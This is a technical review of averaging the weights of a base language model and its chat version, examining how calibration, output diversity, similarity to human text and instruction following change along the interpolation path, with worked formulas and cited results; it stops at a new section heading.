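# Output diversity and calibration on the weight path between a chat model and its base model

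## The path between a chat model and its base model, and the measures used along it

A large language model starts as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. If a base model is given the first lines of a letter, it continues the letter, but it may follow a question with either an answer or more questions, since web pages of both kinds exist. Developers then train the network further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. This second stage, called post-training, turns the base model into a chat model, which follows instructions. Most developers of open-weight models, whose numerical weights anyone can download, publish both versions.

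Post-training usually makes a model overconfident and tends to make it give much the same answer each time it is asked the same question. It also makes the model's text statistically less like human text. But a chat model has the same architecture as its base model and began its training from the base model's weights. Anyone with both sets of weights can therefore average them, weight by weight, in any proportion, and the result is normally a working model. A series of these averages forms a path from one model to the other. Researchers have scored models along this path, and the scores provide evidence on whether calibration, diversity and similarity to human text return gradually or all at once, and whether the model still follows instructions when they do.

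### The averaging formula and its endpoints

Let θ stand for the full list of a model's weights. The averaged model is

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

where the mixing weight λ is the chat model's share: 0 gives the base model and 1 the chat model. An experiment that builds models at several values of λ and scores each one is a weight sweep. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, moved λ in steps of a tenth through models from the Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, used steps of an eighth on 18 open-weight models. The averaging itself needs no training and no graphics processors, so nearly all the cost of a sweep lies in testing the models.

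Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that supervised fine-tuning usually changes a weight by less than 0.002. A weight of 0.0500 in the base model might be 0.0520 in the chat model and 0.0505 at λ = 0.25. Some papers instead use a coefficient that multiplies the starting weights, such as δ in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), where δ = 0.3 corresponds to λ = 0.7.

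The chat endpoint is more complicated than the formula suggests, because public "instruct" releases go through several kinds of training in a row. In *RE-Adapt*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) list those used for Llama-3 Instruct: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; rejection sampling, which keeps the best of several generated answers; proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm; and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for any alignment-related post-training. A sweep between a base model and its public release therefore weakens the effects of all these stages together. To attribute an effect to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one would want the checkpoint from just before that stage as the lower endpoint, but İrsoy and colleagues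 note that developers rarely release such checkpoints, especially for the best models. They also note that Meta averaged checkpoints in making Llama 3.3, so one of their "pure" endpoints was already to some extent a mixture.

### Why the average works at all

A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a network that performs badly. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, note that averaging all the layers typically does no better than a network with random weights. One reason is that hidden units have no fixed order. Two networks can learn the same feature in different units, so averaging unit 7 of one with unit 7 of the other can mix unrelated features. A chat model starts with its base model's arrangement of units, and post-training changes the weights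 so little that unit 7 still does roughly the same job in both.

The favourable case is called linear mode connectivity. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) define it as the condition that the averaged model scores at least as high as the corresponding average of the endpoints' scores. They found that it held for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and they cite earlier work in which it failed for models trained from scratch. Their endpoints were models tuned by reinforcement learning on different rewards, and the path between these is shorter than the path from a base model to a chat model. Their result therefore makes it plausible, but does not show, that the condition holds on the longer path.

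Averaging two models' weights, even when it works, is different from averaging their outputs. The two give the same result when fine-tuning has changed only a final linear layer, as Wortsman and colleagues show, but not when it has changed all the layers. A property therefore need not be halfway between its values in the two models at λ = 0.5, so it has to be measured.

The technique came to language models from image classification. WiSE-FT, the method of the 2021 paper, averaged CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, with a version of CLIP fine-tuned on the ImageNet photo collection. The averages kept their accuracy on ImageNet and gained 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods on altered versions of it, such as sketches. The following year Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, averaged many fine-tuned versions of one model with each other. Fleshman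 and Van Durme then brought the idea to base and chat pairs. They subtracted one from the other, treated the difference as a detachable adapter, and added it back at partial strength:

$$\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

This is the same formula with the terms rearranged. They named it partial adaptation and wanted to teach a model new facts while preserving its ability to follow instructions. İrsoy and colleagues adopted the method for their sweeps.

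### SLERP and DARE-TIES

Many sweeps use a variant, usually through mergekit, the open-source software that Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, describe. The most common variant is spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, which follows an arc where plain averaging follows a chord. It treats each block of weights as a long vector, finds the angle Ω between the base vector and the chat vector, and computes

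$$\frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

SLERP follows an arc between two weight vectors to preserve their length. If two vectors of length 1 are at a right angle, their plain average has length 0.71, and SLERP restores it to 1. *SimMerge* (2026) describes SLERP as a way to keep the size of the weights comparable across merges. For a base model and its own chat model, the correction should be tiny because the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, so a SLERP sweep and a linear sweep of the pair are interchangeable for practical purposes. At an angle of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, SLERP at λ = 0.5 multiplies each vector by 0.5006, while the plain average multiplies each by 0.5. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.265 with SLERP and 0.266 with plain averaging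 for Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0.5.

DARE-TIES, which differs more, combines two procedures that both work on the changes δ = θ_chat − θ_base. DARE, from Yu and colleagues, sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a change of 0.001 has a 90% chance of becoming 0 and a 10% chance of becoming 0.01, so its average is still 0.001. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% and sometimes 99% of the changes from supervised fine-tuning with little harm. The method failed on models that had undergone further pretraining, whose changes reached about 0.03.

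The TIES half comes from *TIES-Merging* (2023), which was designed to merge several fine-tuned models at once. It trims small changes, picks the direction that the models' changes favor for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In the combined method, DARE's random deletion replaces the trimming. With one base model and one chat model, there is only one set of changes, so picking a direction has no effect, as *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes about its own use of TIES. This leaves a random subset of the chat model's changes, scaled by λ. On average the result lies on the straight line between the two models, but any one merge lies somewhat off it, and at λ = 1 the merge is not exactly the chat model. Similar curves from DARE-TIES and plain averaging therefore show that random deviations from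 the line have little effect, but they are weak evidence that a really different route would give the same curve.

These formulas don't cover some differences between the endpoints. A chat model may have extra special tokens, such as markers for the start of a user's turn, for which the base model has no weights. İrsoy and colleagues encountered this in Mixtral 8×22B and kept the chat model's values for those tokens at every λ. Arcee's *mergekit* uses rules to fill in the missing weights, but it leaves the user to choose a chat template, the fixed layout that wraps a conversation before the model reads it. A template can't be partly applied, which will matter when interpreting jumps in the curves.

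### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply: of all the answers to which it gives 70%, seven in ten should be correct. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

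$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Take 100 questions in three groups.

| Group | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.45 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The ECE is 0.165. Confidence exceeds accuracy in all three groups, so the ECE equals overall confidence (0.775) minus overall accuracy (0.61). The same relation can be used to estimate average confidence from published figures. On one test in Hu and colleagues' study, Gemma-3-12B's chat model has an ECE of 0.533 and an accuracy of about 40%. If the error is all overconfidence, the model's average confidence must be around 93%.

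ECE has known weaknesses. It depends on the number of groups, and overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. A useless model can also get a perfect score by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. A low ECE therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

In the sweeps, the model chooses its answers from a list. Hu and colleagues report ECE on three tests: MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 fields with up to ten options per question; GPQA, which has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry; and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), which has 23 reasoning tasks on which earlier models scored below the average human rater. The usual procedure takes the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer and that probability as its confidence.

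Calibration over MMLU-Pro's answer options is much narrower than calibration on running text, which requires that words given a 30% probability, for example, turn up 30% of the time, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. Predicting text trains this broader property. A merged model could regain calibration over the options A to J while its probabilities for ordinary prose stayed distorted, and an ECE on MMLU-Pro would not detect the distortion.

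### Entropy and the match to human text

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Four equally likely next words give an entropy of 2 bits. If one word has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Averaged over many tokens, entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next words. Low entropy is appropriate when the next word is predictable, as it is after "the United States of", but it becomes a fault when the model is more certain of the next word than the text it should match justifies.

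Perplexity supplies that comparison. It runs a human text of T tokens through the model and takes the inverse of the (geometric) average probability of each actual next token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give a perplexity of 4. If the third probability drops to 0.001, the perplexity rises to 20, so a single very unlikely token can raise it sharply. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, compare a model's perplexity on human continuations with its perplexity on its own samples. The two should be about equal if the model has learned the distribution of human text. If perplexity is much higher on human text, the model's output has drifted away from that distribution.

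One difficulty in a sweep along the path is choosing the prompt format. Kang and colleagues gave base models only the dialogue and told chat models to continue it as the user, which is reasonable for comparing finished models. Neither format is a natural choice for the models in between, and each favours one end of the path.

Perplexity works token by token, and a model can do well on it and still produce whole texts unlike anything people write. MAUVE compares whole texts. An encoder turns each human text and each model text into a vector, a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into bins, and the result is two histograms, P for people and Q for the model. The natural way to compare histograms is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), but it becomes infinite as soon as people fill a bin that the model leaves empty. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each histogram with a blend,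 R_w = wP + (1 − w)Q, which is never empty where P or Q is not. (The w here has nothing to do with λ.) Sliding w from 0 to 1 traces a curve of points

$$\bigl(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q\|R_w)},\; e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P\|R_w)}\bigr)$$

with c a fixed constant, and the score is the area under the curve. A score of 1 means the two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. The score falls when the model writes things people rarely write, and it also falls when the model never writes things people often do. A chat model with one polished manner fails in the second way even if a human could have written every one of its sentences.

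For questions with a fixed list of answers, such as survey items, there is a simpler measure. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

If people split 50/30/20 over three answers and the model splits 80/15/5, the total variation distance is 0.30, so 30% of the model's probability would have to move to other answers to match the people. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap. Total variation compares the model's answers with a population's, so unlike ECE, it doesn't require a right answer and can also be used for matters of opinion.

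### Output diversity

The measures so far need the model's probabilities or some human reference. Diversity needs only repeated samples for the same prompt, and the trouble is deciding what counts as different. An embedding-based measure turns each of n samples into a vector e and averages the distance between all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr)$$

Three samples with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 have a diversity of 0.2, which is one minus their mean similarity. Word-level measures count distinct word sequences, so paraphrasing the same answer raises the score. A third approach counts distinct answers. NoveltyBench draws ten samples per open-ended prompt and groups those that a reader would regard as the same answer. If ten requests for a joke produce three different jokes, the score is 3, even if the wording of each joke varies.

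These measures can give different results for the same models. *G2* (2025) reports all three kinds for two chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two score about the same on the word-level measure (69.2 for Llama and 69.4 for Qwen), but Qwen is more diverse by embeddings (32.8 against 29.4) and less diverse by distinct answers (3.60 against 4.02). Even when the measures all change in the same direction, the size of the change differs. Raising Llama's sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes unlikely words more likely, increases the word-level score by 12%, the embedding score by 25% and the count of distinct answers by 37%. "Diversity recovers" therefore means something different for each measure, and two sweeps that use different measures are hard to compare.

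The same temperature change lowered the rated quality of the answers from 7.97 to 7.24. Varied answers are easy to produce if they don't have to make sense. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports NoveltyBench counts on the benchmark's hand-picked prompts for a range of models. Gemma-3-12B's chat model gives 2.44 distinct answers. Qwen3-0.6B gives 8.85, but it has a lower utility, NoveltyBench's combined score for novelty and quality, than the larger Qwen3-8B, which gives 4.20 distinct answers. The smaller Qwen's higher count is therefore not good evidence that it is more creative. Base models pose the same problem at the far end of the path, so a count of distinct answers is best read alongside utility.

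### Instruction following

IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as "write at least 400 words" or "mention 'AI' three times". Under strict prompt-level scoring, a prompt passes only if the answer meets every instruction in it, so the score can change more than the model's success rate on single instructions. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently, it passes 73% of prompts with three instructions. If it follows each one 50% of the time, it passes 12.5%. The test has 541 prompts, so chance alone gives a standard error of about two percentage points for scores near 50%.

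In AlpacaEval 2.0, a model answers open-ended questions like those users ask, and another language model judges whether each answer is better than a reference model's. İrsoy and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and a preview version of GPT-4 as the reference. They reported the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the tendency of such judges to prefer longer answers. A model could stop following word-count instructions but keep its helpful manner and much of its win rate, so scores on the two tests need not fall together along the path.

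İrsoy and colleagues did not run AlpacaEval on base models that had no chat template, so its curve has no value at λ = 0 in those cases.

### Recovered share and retained instruction following

An ECE, a count of jokes and a win rate have no common unit. To compare them along one path, it helps to express each as a fraction of the gap between the endpoints. For a property with value m(λ), the recovered share is

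$$r(\lambda) = \frac{m(\lambda) - m(1)}{m(0) - m(1)}$$

which is 0 at the chat model and 1 at the base model. For an instruction-following score s(λ), the retained instruction following is

$$k(\lambda) = \frac{s(\lambda) - s(0)}{s(1) - s(0)}$$

which runs the other way, from 1 at the chat model to 0 at the base model. Hu and colleagues' SLERP merge of Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0.5 serves as an example. On MMLU-Pro the ECE is 0.533 for the chat model, 0.024 for the base model and 0.265 for the merge, so the recovered share is 0.268/0.509, or 0.53. On IFEval the scores are 77.1, 19.4 and 47.5, so the retained share is 28.1/57.7, or 0.49.

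If both properties changed linearly with λ, r would equal 1 − λ and k would equal λ, so they would add up to 1. A sum above 1 means that the merged model recovers a larger share of one property than it loses of the other. In the example, the sum is 1.02, so the gain and loss are about equal. *Model soups* calls the same idea interpolation advantage and defines it as the score of the averaged model minus the average of the individual models' scores.

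The fractions mislead in a few situations. When the endpoints barely differ, the denominator is close to zero. Qwen2.5-7B's base and chat models score 53.67% and 53.72% on BBH, so a merge that reaches 55.51% has a meaningless "recovered share" of −36. The fractions also depend on the choice of scale. If perplexity on human text is 20 for the chat model, 5 for the base model and 10 for a merge, the merge has recovered 67% of the gap in perplexity but 50% of the gap in its logarithm, and both figures are correct. Where the base model's AlpacaEval score is missing, one can only estimate k by dividing the merge's win rate by the chat model's, which overstates k if the base model would have won any comparisons.

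### "Gradual" and "sudden" on a curve with a few points

A sweep samples a curve at perhaps nine or eleven points, so "gradual" and "sudden" describe how the curve changes between those points. A recovery is gradual if the gap closes over many intervals, each contributing roughly its proportional share (0.1 of the gap for steps of a tenth), and sudden if a single interval accounts for most of the gap. Steps of a tenth are too coarse to distinguish a true jump from a steep slope a tenth wide, and the endpoints and midpoint alone are hardly enough to distinguish a gradual recovery from a sudden one.

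In Hu and colleagues' figures for MMLU-Pro, the step from λ = 1 to λ = 0.9 closes 20% of the ECE gap for Gemma-3-12B and 96% for Llama-3.1-8B. By the definition, the Llama recovery is sudden. But a jump right beside an endpoint is suspect, because the step replaces a developer's own release with a file that someone has assembled, and the template or another setting can change along with the weights. *MI-Distillation* (2026), which studied a different path, from an instruction-following model to a reasoning model, found a mostly steady progression with some reversals. It attributed the reversals to mismatches of this kind in prompt format, chat template and the settings for encoding word position.

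Plain averaging and SLERP build almost the same weights, so comparing their results is a useful check. On IFEval, Hu and colleagues' plain averages of Qwen2.5-7B score 43, 27, 50 and 33 as λ goes from 0.3 to 0.6, while the SLERP merges climb steadily from 41 to 53. Swings that large are far beyond sampling error, and they more likely come from a problem in building or testing some of the merges than from the path itself.

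## What theory predicts about the shape of the recovery

A jump in a sweep is easier to judge when there is a predicted curve to compare it with. The simplest prediction assumes that the network is nearly linear in its weights between the base model and the chat model. This assumption may well fail in places, but it gives a definite formula that we can test against measured curves.

### Averaging weights as if it averaged logits

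In its last step, a language model converts a list of scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, into probabilities. The scores are its logits. The conversion, called softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. Let h(θ) be the logits that weights θ produce for some prompt, and let Δ = θ_chat − θ_base. If Δ is small, a first-order expansion around the base model gives

$$h(\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\Delta) \approx h_{\text{base}} + \lambda J\Delta$$

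where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. If the expansion is still accurate at λ = 1, JΔ must equal h_chat − h_base. The logits at any λ are then the weighted average (1 − λ)h_base + λh_chat, and exponentiating turns this sum into a product:

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\, p_{\text{chat}}(y)^{\lambda}$$

So the averaged model's probabilities are a weighted geometric mean of the endpoints' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. This means the logarithm of the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities changes at a constant rate along the path.

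Suppose four tokens could come next. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the chat model gives them 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. At λ = 0.5 the formula gives about 0.76, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. The table shows the top token's probability and the entropy in nats (using natural logarithms) along the whole path.

| λ | Top token's probability | Recovered share | Entropy (nats) | Recovered share |
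|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.28 | 1 |

Entropy and confidence both recover gradually, but confidence lags behind, even though both are calculated from the same four probabilities. Two properties can therefore recover at different rates without having different causes. The first tenth of the path closes only 4% of the gap in confidence here, whereas for Llama-3.1-8B it closed 96% of the gap in calibration error. Something other than this smooth mixing must have produced most of that change in calibration error.

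One invented prompt poorly predicts an average over thousands of questions, especially where the two models give different answers the highest probability. If the base model splits 80/20 between two answers and the chat model splits 20/80, the mixture at λ = 0.5 is 50/50. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, compared with 0.50 for each model alone. On questions like this, confidence falls faster than in the table and can drop below the base model's level.

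The formula is less encouraging for output diversity. If post-training has nearly eliminated some kinds of answer, they should come back late on the path, because a geometric mean stays low when either input is very low. Suppose an answer has a probability of 10% in the base model and one in a million in the chat model. At λ = 0.5 its probability is still only a few hundredths of a percent, and it reaches about 1% only when λ has fallen to 0.2. By comparison, choosing between the two models with equal probability for each answer would give it a probability of about 5%.

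### The link to KL-regularised RLHF

The same geometric mixture appears in the theory of RLHF. The usual objective rewards a model for good responses and penalises it for moving away from a reference model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here r scores response y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a known form:

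$$\pi^*_\beta(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this to work out the effect of mixing the solution with its reference. In the product π_ref^(1−λ) · (π*_β)^λ, the powers of π_ref add up to one and the reward term becomes e^(λr/β), which gives the solution for a penalty of strength β/λ. Mixing at λ = 0.5 therefore gives the model that RLHF would have produced with twice the penalty. As λ approaches 0, the penalty goes to infinity and the mixture approaches the reference.

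The reference model in this derivation is the supervised fine-tuned model, which already follows instructions. If it were the base model, position on the path would correspond to the amount of RLHF. Liu and colleagues point out that a pretrained model can also serve as the reference when sampling, but the β/λ result does not carry over to a public chat release, because its developers did not get from the base model to the chat model by solving this one objective. One can always define a reward for which the result holds, β log(p_chat/p_base), but it only restates everything that post-training changed, including whatever the model learned by imitating example answers.

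The result is also exact only for probabilities of whole responses, and computing these would require a sum over every possible response. Liu and colleagues instead mix the logits one token at a time. The exact mixture gives less probability to an opening when the two models disagree about how to continue it, and the token-by-token version omits this reduction. The omission seems to matter little in practice. Liu and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts at several penalty strengths and compared them with logit mixtures at λ from 0.5 to 10, using a larger model as judge. The mixtures' win rates closely tracked those of the retrained models. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the identity to diffusion models, again with a step-by-step approximation.

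The developers of Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, released both its supervised checkpoint and its final version. Liu and colleagues mixed the two models' logits and, separately, their weights, and scored the results on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Averaging the weights worked but lowered performance. The two methods would have scored the same if the network were exactly linear along the path. They also retrained Zephyr with the penalty doubled, which is equivalent to λ = 0.5, and it scored 7.23 against the original's 7.37. In this sense, half of the preference tuning can be removed with little effect on chat quality, at least when the other endpoint is a supervised model.

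### How close the path is to linear

*Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) explains that linearity is expected because a model is approximately linear in its weights within some small neighbourhood of its starting point. There is only partial evidence on whether post-training stays inside that neighbourhood.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) comes closest to a direct check. The researchers made 36 models by mixing the weights of Llama-2-7B, its chat version and Vicuna-7B, a related fine-tuned model. They computed the log-likelihood of a fixed set of texts under each mixture and plotted the models by these values. The regular grid of mixtures in weight space became a continuous grid in the plot. This is evidence against abrupt changes in the probabilities of ordinary text, although a continuous grid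 can still be curved or compressed at one end. The texts came from a pretraining corpus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same holds for chat prompts.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) tracks the log-probabilities of tokens during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. For a typical token, a linear function of the training step explained about 80% of the variation. This is good support for near-linearity in one stage of post-training, but it omits supervised fine-tuning and follows the training run instead of the straight line between the initial and final weights. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) follows straight lines between the weights of pairs of models fine-tuned towards opposite styles. The style scores rose smoothly with the mixing weight.

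*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) compared mixing weights with mixing logits in independently trained image classifiers, after reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other. Mixing a tenth of one network into the other raised accuracy by about 0.18 percentage points for the 16-times-wider networks, and combining weight mixing with logit mixing beat logit mixing alone. Near an endpoint, the averaged network's logits were close to a constant multiple of the original's. Like a change of temperature, a constant multiple alters confidence without changing the chosen answer. If averaging shrank a chat model's logits in this way, calibration could improve faster near λ = 1 than the geometric mixture allows. This is speculative for language models, but comparing the logits at λ = 0.9 and λ = 1 would be an easy test.

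### How gradual changes in tokens can produce steep scores

Even if every probability changes smoothly, a benchmark score may not. The next two examples are illustrations with invented numbers.

If a task requires 50 independent steps to all succeed, a model with a success rate of 0.99 per step completes it 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). A drop of three percentage points per step, to 0.96, cuts the completion rate to 13%.

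If the per-step rate falls from 0.99 in the chat model to 0.90 in the base model, with its log-odds changing at a constant rate along the path, then by λ = 0.75 it has made only 9% of its total drop, while the task score has made 34%. On this account, performance on long tasks falls early, while the earlier table shows confidence recovering late, so it would be hard to regain calibration without a large loss on long tasks.

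Compounding alone doesn't make the change sudden. In the example, no tenth of the path accounts for more than about 15% of the gap. If the base model got each step of the task right only half the time, the largest share would be about 27%. Real errors are not independent, since a model can correct an earlier mistake, and IFEval prompts contain only a few instructions rather than fifty.

Greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely token, can produce a true jump. Suppose the base model gives token A 60% and token B 40%, and the chat model gives them 20% and 80%. Under the geometric mixture, B's probability is 53% at λ = 0.3 and 49% at λ = 0.2. Sampled answers hardly change, but the greedy answer switches from B to A.

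Different questions in a benchmark would normally switch at different values of λ, so the average could stay smooth. It would jump if many answers depended on the same early choice, such as whether to open with a refusal or to start reasoning aloud. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) may have seen an example of this in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, where visible reasoning appeared abruptly while accuracy rose smoothly on a path from an instruction-following model to a reasoning model.

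Measurements show the same contrast between smooth probabilities and abrupt scores. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of chat models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score was 0.88 without noise and 0.86 with noise of 0.002 per weight. It fell to 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. A score based on likelihoods instead of generated answers changed smoothly. The researchers doubt that an unchanged top token fully explains why the coding score held up at low noise, because the wording of the answers changed there while the answers stayed correct.

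Random noise is a poor substitute for movement toward the base model. Noise produces a plateau followed by a cliff instead of the early loss that compounding predicts, which would be good news if the path to the base model had the same shape. If Qwen's post-training changes are below 0.002 per weight, as Yu and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning, the entire path fits within a distance at which noise lowers the coding score by two points. Yet Hu and colleagues report IFEval scores of 71.4 for Qwen2.5-7B's chat model and 29.4 for its base model, so the direction of a change evidently matters more than its size.

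### Linear mode connectivity and loss barriers

The usual test for linear mode connectivity looks for a barrier, a stretch of the path where models do worse than the endpoints. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the barrier between two networks as

$$B = \max_{\lambda}\, E(\theta(\lambda)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[E(\theta(0)) + E(\theta(1))\bigr]$$

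where E is the error rate; a loss can take its place. They count two networks as linearly mode connected if B is near zero, in practice below 2 percentage points.

In their experiments, they trained an image classifier for a while, copied it, and finished training the two copies on the same data in different random orders. When they made the copies before any training, the midpoint between the two copies' weights did no better than guessing for all but the smallest networks. For the copies to end up connected, ResNet-20 had to be trained for about 3% of its full run before copying, and ResNet-50, on the much larger ImageNet dataset, for about 20%. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists a shared early phase of training as one of two usual conditions for connectivity. The other is deliberately aligning the two networks' units.

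However, starting from the same pretrained model does not guarantee that two fine-tuned models will be connected. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned pretrained language models as text classifiers and found large barriers between some of them. The models fell into clusters and were connected only within each cluster. On one task, the models in one cluster largely ignored word order when tested on unfamiliar data, while those in another relied on shortcuts based on syntax. Models with the same pretraining can therefore be separated when they learn different strategies, and a base model and a chat model arguably differ more in strategy than two classifiers do.

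The definition of a barrier needs care for this pair because, as *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) warns, comparing with the mean of the endpoints can mislead when they perform very differently. If the base model fails 80% of instruction-following prompts and the chat model fails 20%, there is a "barrier" of 30 points even if the failure rate changes linearly between them, since the highest value is 80 and the mean is 50. Rame and colleagues' condition avoids this problem by comparing each averaged model with the weighted average of the endpoints' performance at the same λ.

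By that standard, the answer depends on which score is used. At λ = 0.5, Hu and colleagues' merge of Llama-3.1-8B passes on knowledge, with 36.5% on MMLU-Pro against an endpoint average of 35.2%, but fails on instruction following, with 23.7% on IFEval against an average of 40.4%. Even a pass would not determine the shape of the recovery, because the condition only rules out values below the straight line between the endpoints. A calibration curve that recovers almost completely in the first tenth of the path satisfies it as easily as a gradual one.

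### The sharp-minimum account

Hu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of their results in an appendix. In their account, instruction tuning moves a model into a sharp minimum of the loss, where its outputs have low entropy and high confidence, while the base model sits in a broader basin with higher entropy. The two remain linearly connected, so averaging their weights moves the model out of the sharp minimum towards the flat basin, and earlier work associates flatness with better calibration and generalisation. Hu and colleagues also compare merging to Bayesian model averaging, which combines the predictions of many plausible sets of weights.

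The account fits the direction of the main findings. It gives a reason for calibration to improve as λ falls, and the link between flatness and generalisation suggests why a merged model might be more accurate than both of its parents. But the paper measures neither sharpness nor barriers, and it acknowledges having no formal theory of why such merges keep appearing. It cites Frankle and colleagues for the claim that a fine-tuned model stays connected to its starting point, but their experiments connected models trained from the same starting point and did not test the line from that starting point to a trained model.

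*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines sharpness as the loss's greatest curvature in any direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. This value depends on which loss is used. The base model is near a minimum of the loss on web text and the chat model is near a minimum of other objectives, so comparing their sharpness is meaningful only if both are measured on the same data. Chen and colleagues provide limited evidence for a difference. They describe narrow basins for skills such as coding and a broad basin for basic language ability, but they tested only chat models, and in two of the three main ones the basin for safety was as wide as the one for basic language ability.

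Higher confidence may even go with lower sharpness. For a token with probability p, the curvature of the usual training loss with respect to that token's logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.24 at p = 0.4 and 0.06 at p = 0.94, so the more confident model is flatter by this measure. Chen and colleagues also connect high confidence with flatness. A chat model's minimum could still be sharp if its logits were much more sensitive to its weights than the base model's are, but this needs to be measured, and the appendix only assumes it.

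The account does not predict a shape either. A very narrow chat minimum could explain a jump right next to λ = 1, and Hu and colleagues found such a jump in their safety tests. On ToxiGen, a toxic language test where higher scores are safer, Gemma-3-12B drops from 86.4 at λ = 1 to 58.2 at λ = 0.9, about two thirds of the way to the base model's 43.2. But the same model's calibration error changes fairly steadily along the path. If leaving a narrow minimum had caused the ToxiGen drop, it should have disrupted calibration too, so a cause specific to the safety test is more likely.

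## Comparisons of finished checkpoints: what post-training takes away

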